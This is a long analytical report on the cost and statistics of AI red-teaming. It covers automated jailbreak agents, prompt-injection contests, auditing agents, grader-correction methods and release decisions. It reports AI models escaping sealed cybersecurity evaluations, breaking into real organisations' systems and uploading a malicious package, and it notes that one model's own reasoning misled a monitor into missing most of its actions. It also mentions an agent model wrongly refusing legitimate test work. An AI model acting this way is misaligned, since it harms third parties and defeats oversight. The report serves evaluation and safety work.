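### Dreadnode's three-hour assessment

FAR.AI's staff still designed and supervised the search, but Dreadnode, a security company, has built an agent that takes over much of that work. An operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agent picks attacks, runs them, scores the answers and drafts the report. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) say in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* that the agent shortens the work from weeks to hours.

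In the paper's case study, one operator pursued 68 harmful goals against Meta's Llama 4 Scout without writing any code. The agent ran 674 attacks in about three hours of elapsed time. The paper reports a success rate of 85%, but its results table lists only 401 full jailbreaks (59.5% of the attacks), plus 20 partial ones and 253 refusals. The 85% comes from counting 573 "findings", at least 152 of which must be answers that the table classes as refusals.

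The three hours also don't measure human effort. At five minutes each, the 573 results would take a person 48 hours to review. Most reviewers would start with the 232 that the agent rated critical, which would still take 19 hours. Many of the results are presumably duplicates, since there were about ten attacks per goal, but somebody has to check. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* similarly argues that the scarce skill becomes deciding which of several hundred results reflect a real risk.

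The target, Llama 4 Scout, a mid-size model that Meta released in April 2025, was fairly easy to attack. By the agent's measure, 80% of attacks succeeded even when the agent didn't disguise the request. FAR.AI's results suggest that the best-protected models would be much harder to attack. Dheekonda and colleagues also accept that a full assessment would take days.

The paper includes no formal comparison with expert testers, so it can't show that the agent replaces them. It also doesn't time anyone doing the same assessment by hand, so no measurement supports the "weeks" in its title. All three authors work for Dreadnode, whose product they were testing. Dheekonda did tell Help Net Security that skilled people still do better at long chains of reasoning, new kinds of exploit, and attacks that depend heavily on social context.

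He also said that the model running the agent sometimes refuses to build a legitimate test because it mistakes the operator's aim for a harmful one. Models with strong safeguards do this most in sensitive areas such as self-harm and biological weapons. Dreadnode also had not finished evaluating the agent on biological weapons, so the agent is so far least proven in some of the areas where experts are hardest to find.

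### Comparing people and software directly

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) has the fairest comparison so far of human and automated attacks. The comparison covers prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent act against its user. More than 500 people took part in a contest, and an automated search attacked 29 of the same scenarios.

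At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries per scenario. This comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search had only one run. Only three people attempted every scenario. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two people. On this evidence, the software was roughly as good as a strong individual and clearly worse than a large, varied group.

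The contest didn't control how long people spent, so we can't use it to estimate how many expert hours the search would replace. Nasr and colleagues point out that counting attempts doesn't solve this, since an automated attempt costs almost nothing and a person may need several minutes of thought for each one. A useful trial would give experts, software, and experts with software the same target and budget, and count all the hours each group needed, including set-up and checking.

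A larger study seems to support automation. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 security puzzles. People who used automation on a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, against 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Like the case study, it comes from Dreadnode, which ran the puzzles.

People chose for themselves whether to automate, and those who can write an attack script are probably better at solving such puzzles anyway, which would make automation look more effective than it is. People also tend to automate when a puzzle is hard, which would bias the comparison the other way. These data don't show how large either bias is. More than half of the "automated" cases also included work by hand.

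Successful manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes and automated ones 11.6. These times also need care, because Mulla and colleagues started the clock at a person's first attempt and so missed any time spent writing a script beforehand, and because people have little reason to write a script for a puzzle they can solve by hand in two minutes. Nobody solved two of the 30 puzzles manually, but about half of those who automated solved them. This is probably the study's best evidence that software can do something people can't.

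### Agents that audit

An auditing agent is a language model with tools for investigating another model. It can hold hundreds of long conversations with the target, follow up on suspicious answers and write up what it finds. This could save a lot of time, because a person testing how a model behaves after fifty exchanges has to go through all fifty.

Researchers can measure how well such agents work by planting a behaviour in a model and checking whether the agents find it, as Marks and colleagues did with human teams. *AuditBench* (2026) does this on a much larger scale, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Agents did best with tools that helped them question the model from outside. This is somewhat surprising because the only team that failed in the earlier experiment was also the only one without inside access. Agents may have done better because they can ask far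 more questions than people, but the two experiments also used different models and behaviours.

The hours an agent saves depend on how long its reports take to check as well as on its success rate, and published measurements of those savings are hard to find. Suppose an auditor needs 20 hours to investigate a model without help, or two hours to check an agent's report. If the report settles the question 40% of the time and the auditor does the full investigation otherwise, the average is 2 + 0.6 × 20 = 14 hours, a saving of 30%. With these figures, the agent saves time if it settles more than 10% of cases.

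In a real audit, though, there may be nothing to find. If an agent reports no problem, there could still be one, so a careful auditor would still do the full investigation and spend 22 hours instead of 20. The saving therefore depends on how far the auditor can trust a clean report, and a test in which every model has a planted behaviour can't show how reliable clean reports are.

An agent's report can be too long to use, as the Hugging Face investigators found. An auditor should ask the agent for a short list of claims, each with a link to the evidence, and check a random sample of what the agent dismissed.

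### Crowdworkers, contests and salaried experts

Findings from cheaper workers need the same checking as findings from software. The right way to compare these workers with experts is by cost per confirmed finding, which is the total cost of searching and triage (sorting real findings from duplicates and mistakes) divided by the number of confirmed findings.

Published figures cover only parts of this sum. Nasr's contest awarded a total of $14,600 to its top seven competitors, plus $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge. At $130 an hour, $14,600 would buy 112 hours of an engineer's time, or about 13 minutes per participant. But the organisers also paid for the platform and the models, and human judges settled appeals when the automatic scoring went wrong.

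In Anthropic's follow-up bounty, the 1,736 hours that produced the one high-risk finding would have cost $173,600 at $100 an hour. If the finding earned the top reward of $35,000, hiring experts at that rate would have been cheaper only if they had found it in under 350 hours. The person who found it reported spending 30 hours, but the organiser couldn't have known in advance whom to hire.

Triage can change the ranking. The figures below are invented, with checking at $130 an hour, and leave out platform fees and recruitment:

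| | Crowdworkers | Contest | Salaried experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 500 hours at $20: $10,000 | Prizes: $25,000 | 200 hours at $130: $26,000 |
| Reports to check | 300 | 100 | 20 |
| Expert hours of triage | 100 (20 minutes each) | 100 (one hour each) | 20 (one hour each) |
| Cost of triage | $13,000 | $13,000 | $2,600 |
| Confirmed findings | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| **Cost per finding** | **$2,875** | **$3,167** | **$2,600** |
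| **Expert hours per finding** | **12.5** | **8.3** | **20** |

Hiring experts costs the least money here but uses the most expert time. An organiser with enough money and too few experts should prefer the contest. If each crowdworker report took 40 minutes to check, the crowdworkers would cost $4,500 and use 25 expert hours per finding, more money and more expert time than either alternative. An organiser can measure the checking time by having an expert check twenty or thirty reports before paying for hundreds.

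The table also gives every finding equal weight. Crowdworkers testing whether a model helps with growing a virus would either miss the dangerous answers or send a virologist hundreds of harmless ones. Contests can attract specialists, but participants' effort is uneven. On Dreadnode's puzzles, 41% of users never solved one, and a single user made more than a sixth of all attempts.

### Automating first

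Running software before experts begin can save their time by finding the easy weaknesses first. In the earlier chatbot example, two teams with different skills found about 16.6 of the twenty weaknesses in 100 hours, but one team spent most of its 50 hours on the ten easy ones. If software found all ten, the organiser could give the full 100 hours to the team that is good at finding the hard ones. That team would find about 8.6 of the ten hard weaknesses, for a total of about 18.6.

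Critics object that automation mostly repeats known attacks, and the evidence largely supports them. FAR.AI and Dreadnode both worked from catalogues, and Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among their search's successful attacks. A developer may already have trained its model to resist everything in a public catalogue, so an automated run that finds no successful attacks might show only that the model resists published ones.

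*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes a system that proposes its own attacks. These succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 75% for attacks that people had developed, and using both worked better than using either alone. This shows that the system's attacks were effective, but not that they were new in kind. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that people often miss strange-looking inputs that software can find when it has access to a model's internals. So people and software each miss some attacks, and the ones people miss are probably cheaper to cover, since software can try odd inputs overnight.

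AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 even after OpenAI had run an automated search for them, which is a good reason not to rely on automation alone. It can still be worth automating first, because without that search the experts might have spent some of their hours on attacks that a machine could have found.

When automated testing comes first, experts who have just read a list of 200 results will tend to look for similar ones, and may spend the week refining attacks that already work. An organiser can guard against this by having one or two experts start without seeing the list, then comparing their findings with it afterwards. The organiser should also book the experts before the automated run begins, because it is tempting to cancel them if the run finds no problems.

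## Sharing review between automated graders and experts

Organisers can collect far more transcripts than their experts can read. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company searched 141,006 evaluation runs for cases where its Claude models had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. It found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. If experts spent 15 minutes on each run, reading them all would take about 35,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 23 people at 1,500 project hours each. This estimate is optimistic, because the runs behind the incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours each.

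Anthropic began the review on 23 July, using AI agents to do the searching, and found the three incidents the next day. In September, it disclosed that the search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. These transcripts, which staff came across in August while assembling material for METR, contained a fourth incident, from January.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Reading those 9.2 million transcripts would have taken people 2.3 million hours at 15 minutes each.

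Finding the four known incidents again is a weak test of the search. Even if those four were typical of the incidents it should catch, a search that finds just under half of all incidents would have a 5% chance of finding all four. Anthropic also knew what the four incidents looked like when it designed the search.

Reading a random sample wouldn't rule out missed incidents either. If experts read 1,000 transcripts the software had set aside and found no incidents, the rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, or about 1.4 million transcripts. For events this rare, a company has to rely mostly on its search. When harm is more common, a few dozen expert hours can reveal much more about what the software misses.

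### Why the grader's own count is wrong

Suppose a developer has 10,000 transcripts from tests of a new model. An automated grader flags 200 of them as harmful, and 60% of the flags are correct. Of the 9,800 transcripts it doesn't flag, 0.5% are harmful. Experts have 50 hours and need 15 minutes per transcript, so they can read 200. The true numbers, which the developer doesn't know, are:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
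|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 49 | 9,751 | 9,800 |
| **Total** | **169** | **9,831** | **10,000** |

The grader's estimate of the harmful rate is 2.0%, and the true rate is 1.69%. The two are fairly close only because the 49 misses offset some of the 80 false alarms.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how this bias depends on the true rate. The grader catches 71% of harmful transcripts, which is its sensitivity, and correctly passes 99.2% of harmless ones, which is its specificity. On average, its raw rate is:

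**Raw rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)**

With these error rates, the grader overstates the rate of harm when the true rate is below 2.7% and understates it when the true rate is higher. If the next model were twice as harmful, the raw rate would rise only from 2.0% to 3.2%, so the developer would see a 60% increase instead of a 100% increase.

Solving the formula for the true rate gives a correction that statisticians call the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

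**True rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

The correction is inexact because the developer has to estimate the grader's error rates from transcripts that experts have labelled. A random sample of 200 will contain only three or four harmful transcripts, far too few to measure sensitivity. Small errors in the specificity estimate matter too. An estimate of 98.5% instead of 99.2% would lower the corrected rate from 1.69% to about 0.7%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that corrected estimates can become unstable when few expert labels are available.

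The standard error is the typical size of the random error in an estimate. If experts read 200 random transcripts and the developer ignores the grader, the standard error is √(0.0169 × 0.9831 ÷ 200), or 0.91 percentage points. Using the same 200 labels for the Rogan-Gladen correction gives about 1.08 points, so the developer would do better to ignore the grader.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats human reading alone. Even in the best case, where half of the outputs are harmful, a grader that is equally accurate on harmful and harmless outputs must be right more than 85% of the time. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough. One was accurate enough on another benchmark, so the result depends on the task as well as the grader.

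### Correcting the count with prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. As Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, explain, it takes the grader's rate on all the transcripts and subtracts the grader's average error on those that experts have read:

**Estimate = grader's rate on all transcripts − average of (grader's label − expert's label)**

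A label is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. If the grader flags four of 200 random transcripts, and experts read all 200 and judge three to be harmful, the grader's average error is 1/200, or 0.5 percentage points. Subtracting that error from the grader's rate of 2.0% gives an estimate of 1.5%. Survey statisticians have long used the same method for simple rates like this one, under the name "difference estimator".

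If experts read *n* transcripts and the grader labels a separate set of *N*, the standard error is:

**√(variance of (grader's label − expert's label) ÷ *n* + variance of grader's labels ÷ *N*)**

Here the developer wants the rate among these 10,000 transcripts and already has all their grades, so the second term drops out. The first term depends almost entirely on how often the grader and the experts disagree. They disagree on 129 of the 10,000 transcripts, or 1.29%, which gives a standard error of about 0.80 percentage points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) expresses this variance in terms of the grader's sensitivity and specificity, so a planner with rough values for both can predict the precision before the experts start reading.

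The gain over 0.91 is small because many of the flags are wrong. When harm is rare, the plain version of the method improves on a random sample only if more than about half of the flags are correct, because otherwise the false alarms add more noise than the correct flags remove.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by letting the developer choose how much weight to give the grader:

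**Estimate = λ × grader's rate on all transcripts + average of (expert's label − λ × grader's label)**

Setting λ to 0 ignores the grader, and setting it to 1 gives the plain version. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) notes that the best value is closely related to the correlation between the grader's and the experts' labels. In the example, the best λ is the harmful rate among flagged transcripts minus the rate among unflagged ones, or 0.6 − 0.005 = 0.595. With that value, the standard error falls to 0.70 points.

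In theory, the tuned version is essentially never worse than ignoring the grader. But a random sample of 200 will contain about four flagged transcripts, too few to choose λ well. The developer should choose λ using data from an earlier exercise if it can. A value chosen in advance doesn't bias the estimate, though a bad one makes it less precise.

### Choosing how many to read from each group

Reading a sample of 200 transcripts with only four flagged is also a poor use of expert time. The expert's answer is hard to predict for a flagged transcript, which has a 60% chance of being harmful, while an unflagged one is almost certainly harmless. Stratified sampling, which takes a separate random sample from each group, lets the developer read more of the flagged transcripts.

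Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives the split with the smallest standard error:

**Number to read in a group = total to read × (group size × standard deviation) ÷ (sum of group size × standard deviation over all groups)**

For a yes-or-no label, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the harmful rate in the group. It is 0.49 for flagged transcripts and 0.071 for unflagged ones. Multiplying each by its group size gives 98 and 691, so experts should read 25 flagged transcripts and 175 unflagged ones. Most of the reading still goes to unflagged transcripts because there are 49 times as many of them.

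To estimate the overall rate, the developer multiplies the rate found in each group by that group's share of the transcripts, then adds the results. The standard error is:

**√(sum of share² × variance within the group ÷ number read in the group)**

This comes to 0.56 points. A simple random sample would need about 534 transcripts, or 133 expert hours, to be as precise.

The developer doesn't know the rates in advance, but rough guesses are good enough. If it reads 50 flagged and 150 unflagged transcripts instead, the standard error rises to only 0.58 points.

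Some transcripts also take longer to read than others. If the cost per transcript differs between groups, the formula becomes:

**Number to read in a group = budget × (group size × standard deviation ÷ √cost) ÷ (sum of group size × standard deviation × √cost over all groups)**

Suppose a flagged transcript takes 30 minutes to review, because the expert must decide whether an answer would help someone do harm, and an unflagged one takes ten. The 50 hours then cover 20 flagged and 240 unflagged transcripts, with a standard error of 0.50 points. Keeping the old ratio of one flagged transcript to seven unflagged would give 0.51, so the split hardly needs adjusting for small differences in reading time.

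The groups used to sample transcripts for expert review don't have to depend on the grader. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which is why The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls them a problem in the evaluation supply chain. Grouping transcripts by who built the test is easy and keeps the sample from missing a small supplier by chance, even though nobody could have known beforehand which partner's tests would produce the incidents.

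### When experts find no misses

The standard error of 0.56 points describes how much the estimate would vary over many repetitions, but any single sample can be misleading. Each unflagged transcript that experts read stands for 56 transcripts, including itself. If they find one harmful transcript among the 175, the developer estimates 56 misses, and if they find two, 112. There is a 42% chance that they find none, which would make the estimate zero.

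Suppose they find no harmful transcripts in the unflagged sample, and 15 of the 25 flagged transcripts turn out to be harmful. The estimated overall rate is then 1.2%. If the developer puts the observed rates into the formula, the unflagged group contributes no variance, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.8% to 1.6%. The true rate of 1.69% lies outside this interval.

Even if all 175 transcripts in a sample are clean, the rule of three allows a miss rate of up to about 1.7%, or 168 harmful transcripts that the grader didn't flag, which is more than the 120 it caught. Lee and colleagues deal with a similar problem when calculating their intervals by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group of expert labels, so that a perfect score in a small sample isn't treated as certainty.

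### Selecting transcripts one at a time

Many graders give a probability instead of a simple flag, so the developer can set a separate chance of expert review for each transcript. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) describes a method in which experts more often label the items the model is uncertain about, while the estimate relies on the model's predictions where it is confident.

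The estimate stays unbiased if the developer corrects for the unequal chances. For each transcript, it records:

**Grader's score + (expert's label − grader's score) ÷ chance of review**

The second part applies only if an expert read the transcript. For example, if an expert reads a transcript that had a 5% chance of review, the grader's error on it counts 20 times to account for similar transcripts that nobody read. Averaging the results over all transcripts gives the estimated rate.

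*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) shows that a transcript's chance of expert review should be proportional to the square root of the grader's expected squared error on it, up to a maximum of 100%. If the grader's score is a well-calibrated probability *p*, that square root is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). A transcript with a score of 50% should therefore have about five times the chance of review of one with a score of 1%. If there are only two scores, 60% and 0.5%, the rule gives the same seven-to-one ratio as Neyman allocation.

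Their paper also answers a question that earlier methods left open, which is how many transcripts to grade in the first place. If every graded transcript has the same chance of expert review, the best chance is:

**√((grader's cost ÷ expert's cost) × *E* ÷ (*V* − *E*))**

If the grader's average squared error, *E*, is close to or greater than the variance of the experts' labels, *V*, the grader isn't worth using and experts should label everything.

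In the example, *E* is 0.0129 and *V* is 0.0166. An expert reading costs $32.50 at the $130 an hour used earlier. If grading costs 10 cents per transcript, experts should read about one in ten. A budget of $6,500 would then pay for grading about 1,900 transcripts and reading 194 of them. Grading the other 8,100 would cost $810, the price of 25 expert readings, and would barely improve the estimate of the rate. The developer might still pay for it to find harmful transcripts.

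On Chatbot Arena data, active selection reached a chosen level of precision with about 40% of the budget that expensive labels alone would need. But the "expert" in that test was a larger language model, and the researchers could set their selection rule using data from related comparisons. Without such data, they used the first 200 expensive labels to estimate the rule's inputs. Collecting that many labels would take all 50 expert hours available to the developer in the example. On a dataset with human labels, choosing items by uncertainty was only slightly better than choosing them at random and correcting for the grader's errors.

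Active selection can also make the estimate worse if the grader is confident and wrong. Suppose it gives a score of 0.01% to a type of transcript that is harmful 5% of the time. Experts will rarely read transcripts of this type. With 200 readings, as in the example, any harmful one they find will count for about 400 transcripts and add about four percentage points to the estimate. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) mixes active selection with uniform sampling, in proportions that depend on how good the uncertainty scores are, so that the result is never worse than with uniform sampling alone. A simpler precaution is to guarantee every transcript a minimum chance of review.

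### Estimating a rate or finding the worst case

Most of these methods estimate the rate of harm well but don't find much of the harm itself. If the developer needs to know whether the model ever gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent, experts should read the flagged transcripts first, starting with those that look most serious.

| How experts spend 50 hours | Standard error of the rate | Harmful transcripts they can expect to read |
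|---|---|---|
| 200 at random, ignoring the grader | 0.91 points | 3.4 |
| 200 at random, plain prediction-powered | 0.80 points | 3.4 |
| 200 at random, tuned prediction-powered | 0.70 points | 3.4 |
| 25 flagged and 175 unflagged (Neyman) | 0.56 points | 16 |
| All 200 flagged | Misses not measured | 120 |

If experts read only the flagged transcripts, they find 120 of the 169 harmful ones and learn exactly how many flags were correct. They learn nothing about the other 9,800 transcripts, so the developer would report a harmful-transcript rate of 1.2% whether the grader had missed 49 harmful transcripts or 900.

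The case for reading flagged transcripts first is stronger when the event is rarer, because a random sample is more likely to miss it. If Anthropic's experts had read 200 of the 141,006 runs at random, they would have had less than a 1% chance of seeing any of the six that led to the first three incidents.

A developer can split expert time between flagged and unflagged transcripts, for example by spending 25 hours on the 100 most serious-looking flagged transcripts and 25 hours on 100 random unflagged ones. If all 100 unflagged transcripts are clean, the grader could still have missed harm in up to about 3% of the full unflagged set, or 294 transcripts. This limit is weak but much more useful than having none. The 100 flagged transcripts won't give a reliable estimate of how many flags are correct, because the developer picked the ones most likely to be harmful. The developer can stop reading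 flagged transcripts once nothing in the rest could change its decision, and spend the remaining hours on unflagged ones.

### When experts disagree

All these corrections treat the expert's label as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that human reviewers agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disputes, but reviewers in safety work often disagree. The specialists who reviewed FAR.AI's requests disagreed about chemistry and explosives, and Anthropic says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence from the four incidents meant.

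An expert's judgement can also change with more time. In July, Anthropic thought the first three incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude's written reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. By September, researchers had rerun the models from different points in the transcripts and examined their internal activity. They concluded that the reasoning was biased and that the models had acted recklessly. If experts have only 15 minutes per transcript, some of their labels will be first impressions like Anthropic's in July.

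Having two experts read every transcript is usually a bad way to deal with this. In the example, it would cut the sample from 200 transcripts to 100 and raise the standard error from 0.56 to about 0.79 points. If the aim is to estimate how often a typical expert would call a transcript harmful, and transcripts are plentiful, an hour spent reading new ones always adds more precision than an hour spent rereading old ones.

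Second readings are more valuable when mistakes mostly go in one direction. Suppose experts wrongly call 1% of harmless transcripts harmful. Among the 9,800 unflagged transcripts, this would add about 98 false misses to the 49 real ones, tripling the estimate. Reading more transcripts wouldn't help, because the error rate would stay the same.

The remedy that takes the least expert time is to have a second expert check every unflagged transcript that the first expert judges harmful. This would mean checking two or three transcripts on average, which would take about 40 minutes, and each mistake caught would remove 56 transcripts from the estimate. Double-checking a flagged transcript improves the rate estimate less, because each one represents only eight transcripts, but it may still be worth the time if that transcript alone could delay a release.

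Checking only the positive labels doesn't reveal harm that the first expert missed. To measure these misses, the organiser can have a second expert read 20 random transcripts without seeing the first expert's labels, which takes five hours. If real misses are too rare to show up in 20 transcripts, the organiser can add a few from earlier exercises that several experts have agreed are harmful. When two experts keep disagreeing about the same kind of answer, the grading rules are probably unclear, and spending an hour rewriting them will help more than asking a third expert.

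### Graders that fail on new kinds of output

A grader that worked well on older transcripts may fail on newer ones. Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems, a prompted model with a second filter, on the three incidents it studied in depth. In one, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Mythos 5's explanations had led the monitor to classify the activity as harmless.

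Another Anthropic classifier, which blocks dangerous actions in its coding product, would have stopped 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the actions in the incident involving an unreleased research model. The monitor that missed Mythos 5 would have caught the research model's incident, mainly because that model noticed the harm and wrote about it. A single sensitivity figure for a grader hides such differences. It helps to have two graders that use different evidence, and experts could review a larger share of the transcripts on which the graders disagree.

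Changes in the model also affect the statistical corrections. Suppose the developer tests a later version and the grader flags 400 of 10,000 transcripts, twice as many as before. Reusing the old prediction-powered correction gives a harmful rate of about 3.7%, while the Rogan-Gladen formula gives about 4.5%. If the later model produces more harm of the same kinds, the Rogan-Gladen figure is right, because that method allows the harmful rate to change as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. This is the main argument for using Rogan-Gladen despite its larger standard error.

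If the model produces a kind of harm that the grader handles differently, both corrections are wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* cautions that a mismatch between old labels and new outputs can create a bias that its proposed checks wouldn't detect. The safest course is to collect new expert labels whenever the model, its safeguards or the grader changes.

When experts label new transcripts, they should include a random sample of unflagged ones, because nobody can tell a grader to look for a failure that nobody has thought of. How well this works depends on how common the failure is. If 100 of the 9,800 unflagged transcripts contain a new kind of harm that the grader never flags, a random sample of 175 has an 83% chance of including at least one of them. If only 20 do, the chance is 30%.

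A random sample also can't include transcripts that are missing from the collection. If the set that Anthropic found in August lay outside the original 141,006 runs, reading every one of those runs would not have revealed the fourth incident. Before experts start reading, an engineer should check that the collection is complete by comparing it with independent records, such as billing data or server logs.

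## Choosing the cases where expert time can change the conclusion

Before experts attack a model or read its transcripts, someone has to decide which risks they should spend their time on. Sometimes the most frightening risk is the wrong choice, because no result the testers can get in the time available would change what the developer does.

### The value of information

Businesses face the same problem when they consider paying for a survey or a trial before making a choice. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, showed how to put a number on what such a test is worth. They compare the action that looks best before the test with the one that looks best after it. If the result leaves the choice unchanged, its value is zero. Otherwise its value is the improvement in the expected payoff from switching. Averaging over all the possible results gives the expected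 value of sample information:

**Value of a test = sum over results of (chance of the result × expected payoff of the best action given that result) − expected payoff of the best action without the test**

No test can have a higher value than a perfect test, which always reveals the truth. A test's expected net gain is its value minus its cost, and the test is worth doing only if that gain is positive.

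These methods have spread well beyond business. Ades (2004) described growing interest in using them in medicine to identify where doctors need more research before choosing a treatment. *Sequential Decisions* states a basic theorem that it is always better to wait for evidence if it is free and might change a decision. An AI developer rarely gets evidence free, because expert hours cost money and waiting delays the release. The developer therefore has to consider how likely the evidence is to change its decision and how much that change would be worth.

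### A release decision in numbers

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a severe weakness. Releasing the model with the weakness would cost $5 million, and safeguards that prevent the harm would cost $200,000. Experts confirm every finding, so the test produces no false alarms.

Without a test, releasing the model unchanged has an expected cost of 50 units (10% of 500). Adding safeguards costs 20 units, so the developer should add them by default. Releasing it unchanged becomes the better choice only if the chance of a weakness falls below the decision threshold of 4% (20 ÷ 500).

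In this example, a finding would not change the decision, because the developer already plans to add safeguards. It might help engineers design better safeguards, but the example leaves out that benefit. Only a clean result can change the decision, and only if it is convincing enough.

Out of 1,000 models like this one, 100 would have the weakness. A test with a 50% detection probability finds it in 50 of them. The other 950 models get a clean result, but 50 of those have the weakness, so a clean result leaves a 5.3% chance of a weakness. That is still above 4%, so the developer adds safeguards whatever the result, and the test has no value for this decision.

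A test with a 90% detection probability misses only 10 of the 100, so 10 of the 910 models with clean results have the weakness, or 1.1%. After a clean result, the developer can now release the model without safeguards, at an expected cost of 5.5 units instead of 20. This saves 14.5 units in the 91% of cases where the result is clean, so the test is worth about 13 units, compared with 18 for a perfect test.

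For any detection probability *d*, the developer saves the 20 units whenever the result is clean and loses 500 whenever the test misses a weakness:

**Value = 20 × (1 − 0.1*d*) − 500 × 0.1 × (1 − *d*) = 48*d* − 30**

If this is negative, the developer ignores the clean result and the value is zero. The break-even detection probability is 62.5%.

To turn this into hours, suppose the testers would come across the weakness once every 50 hours on average. The discovery curve then gives a detection probability of 1 − e^(−0.02*h*) after *h* hours. Reaching 62.5% takes about 49 hours, and reaching 90% takes about 115. At $130 an hour, 115 hours cost about $15,000 and save an expected $132,000. A 45-hour test costs almost $6,000 and saves nothing.

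Raiffa and Schlaifer also give a quick way to rule out tests that are too large. Nobody should spend more on a test than perfect information would be worth, here $180,000, or about 1,385 hours at $130 an hour. A 115-hour test would capture 13.2 of the 18 units, leaving only 4.8 to gain, and extending it by more than about 370 hours would cost more than those units are worth. If $130 were the full cost of an hour, the best length would be about 215 hours. When experts are scarce, though, each hour has to achieve more than the same expert could have achieved on another case, so the best length is shorter.

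### Why spreading hours thinly can buy nothing

The developer from earlier sections has 400 expert hours and nine combinations of risk and evaluation stage. Suppose each combination involves a separate decision with the numbers above, and any expert can work on any combination. An even split gives each combination about 44 hours and a 59% chance of detecting a weakness if one exists. After a clean result, the chance of a weakness is still 4.4%, just above the threshold, so even nine clean results would give the developer no reason to change any of the decisions.

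It does much better by testing fewer cases and adding safeguards to the rest without testing them:

| Cases tested | Hours for each | Value of each test | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 50 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 6 | 67 | 5.3 | 32 |
| 5 | 80 | 8.3 | 42 |
| 4 | 100 | 11.5 | 46 |
| 3 | 133 | 14.7 | 44 |
| 2 | 200 | 17.1 | 34 |

Testing four cases is best, but three or five would be nearly as good. A planner only needs to avoid testing so many cases that none gets enough expert time.

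### How the answer depends on the inputs

The next table changes one number in the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Decision threshold | Hours before a test is worth anything | Value of a 115-hour test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 49 | 13.2 |
| 20% chance of a weakness | 4% | 90 | 6.4 |
| 5% chance of a weakness | 4% | 12 | 16.6 |
| 3% chance of a weakness | 4% | 0 | 13.0 |
| Loss of 2,000 | 1% | 120 | 0 |
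| Safeguards cost 40 | 8% | 12 | 31.4 |
| Testers need 100 hours on average | 4% | 98 | 2.8 |

When the chance of a weakness is 3%, the developer would release the model without testing it, so only a finding would change the decision. Any hour of testing might produce one, so even the first hour has some value, and a 44-hour test is worth 8.5 units. Spreading hours thinly therefore loses much less value across cases where the developer would otherwise release the model.

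The same test is worthless in the row with a loss of 2,000, even though the risk is more severe, because the result can't change the decision. When the loss is that large, the developer should add safeguards unless it is almost certain that the weakness is absent, and 115 hours of testing can't provide that certainty. It makes more sense to add the safeguards and then test whether they work. If they prevent only 90% of the harm, the remaining expected loss is 10% of 2,000 × 10%, or 20 units, as much as the safeguards cost. Experts could probably do more good by attacking the safeguards than by looking for proof that the developer doesn't need them.

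All these figures assume that the testers would eventually find the weakness. If there is a 40% chance that they lack the skill to find it, the detection probability cannot exceed 60%. That is below the break-even point of 62.5%, so even a thousand hours from this team would be worth nothing, and the developer should spend its money on a different specialist.

### How much a clean result proves

In the July preprint *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean result should change the odds that a model's risk is elevated rather than acceptable. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if the risk is elevated, divided by its probability if the risk is acceptable. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio close to 0 means it is strong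 evidence of safety.

In the release example, the odds of a weakness start at 1 to 9 (a 10% chance) and have to fall to 1 to 24 (4%). A clean result therefore needs a ratio of 9/24, or 0.375, to change the decision. Kaur derives the same requirement from the costs of the two possible mistakes:

**Required ratio = 1 ÷ (loss ratio × odds before the test)**

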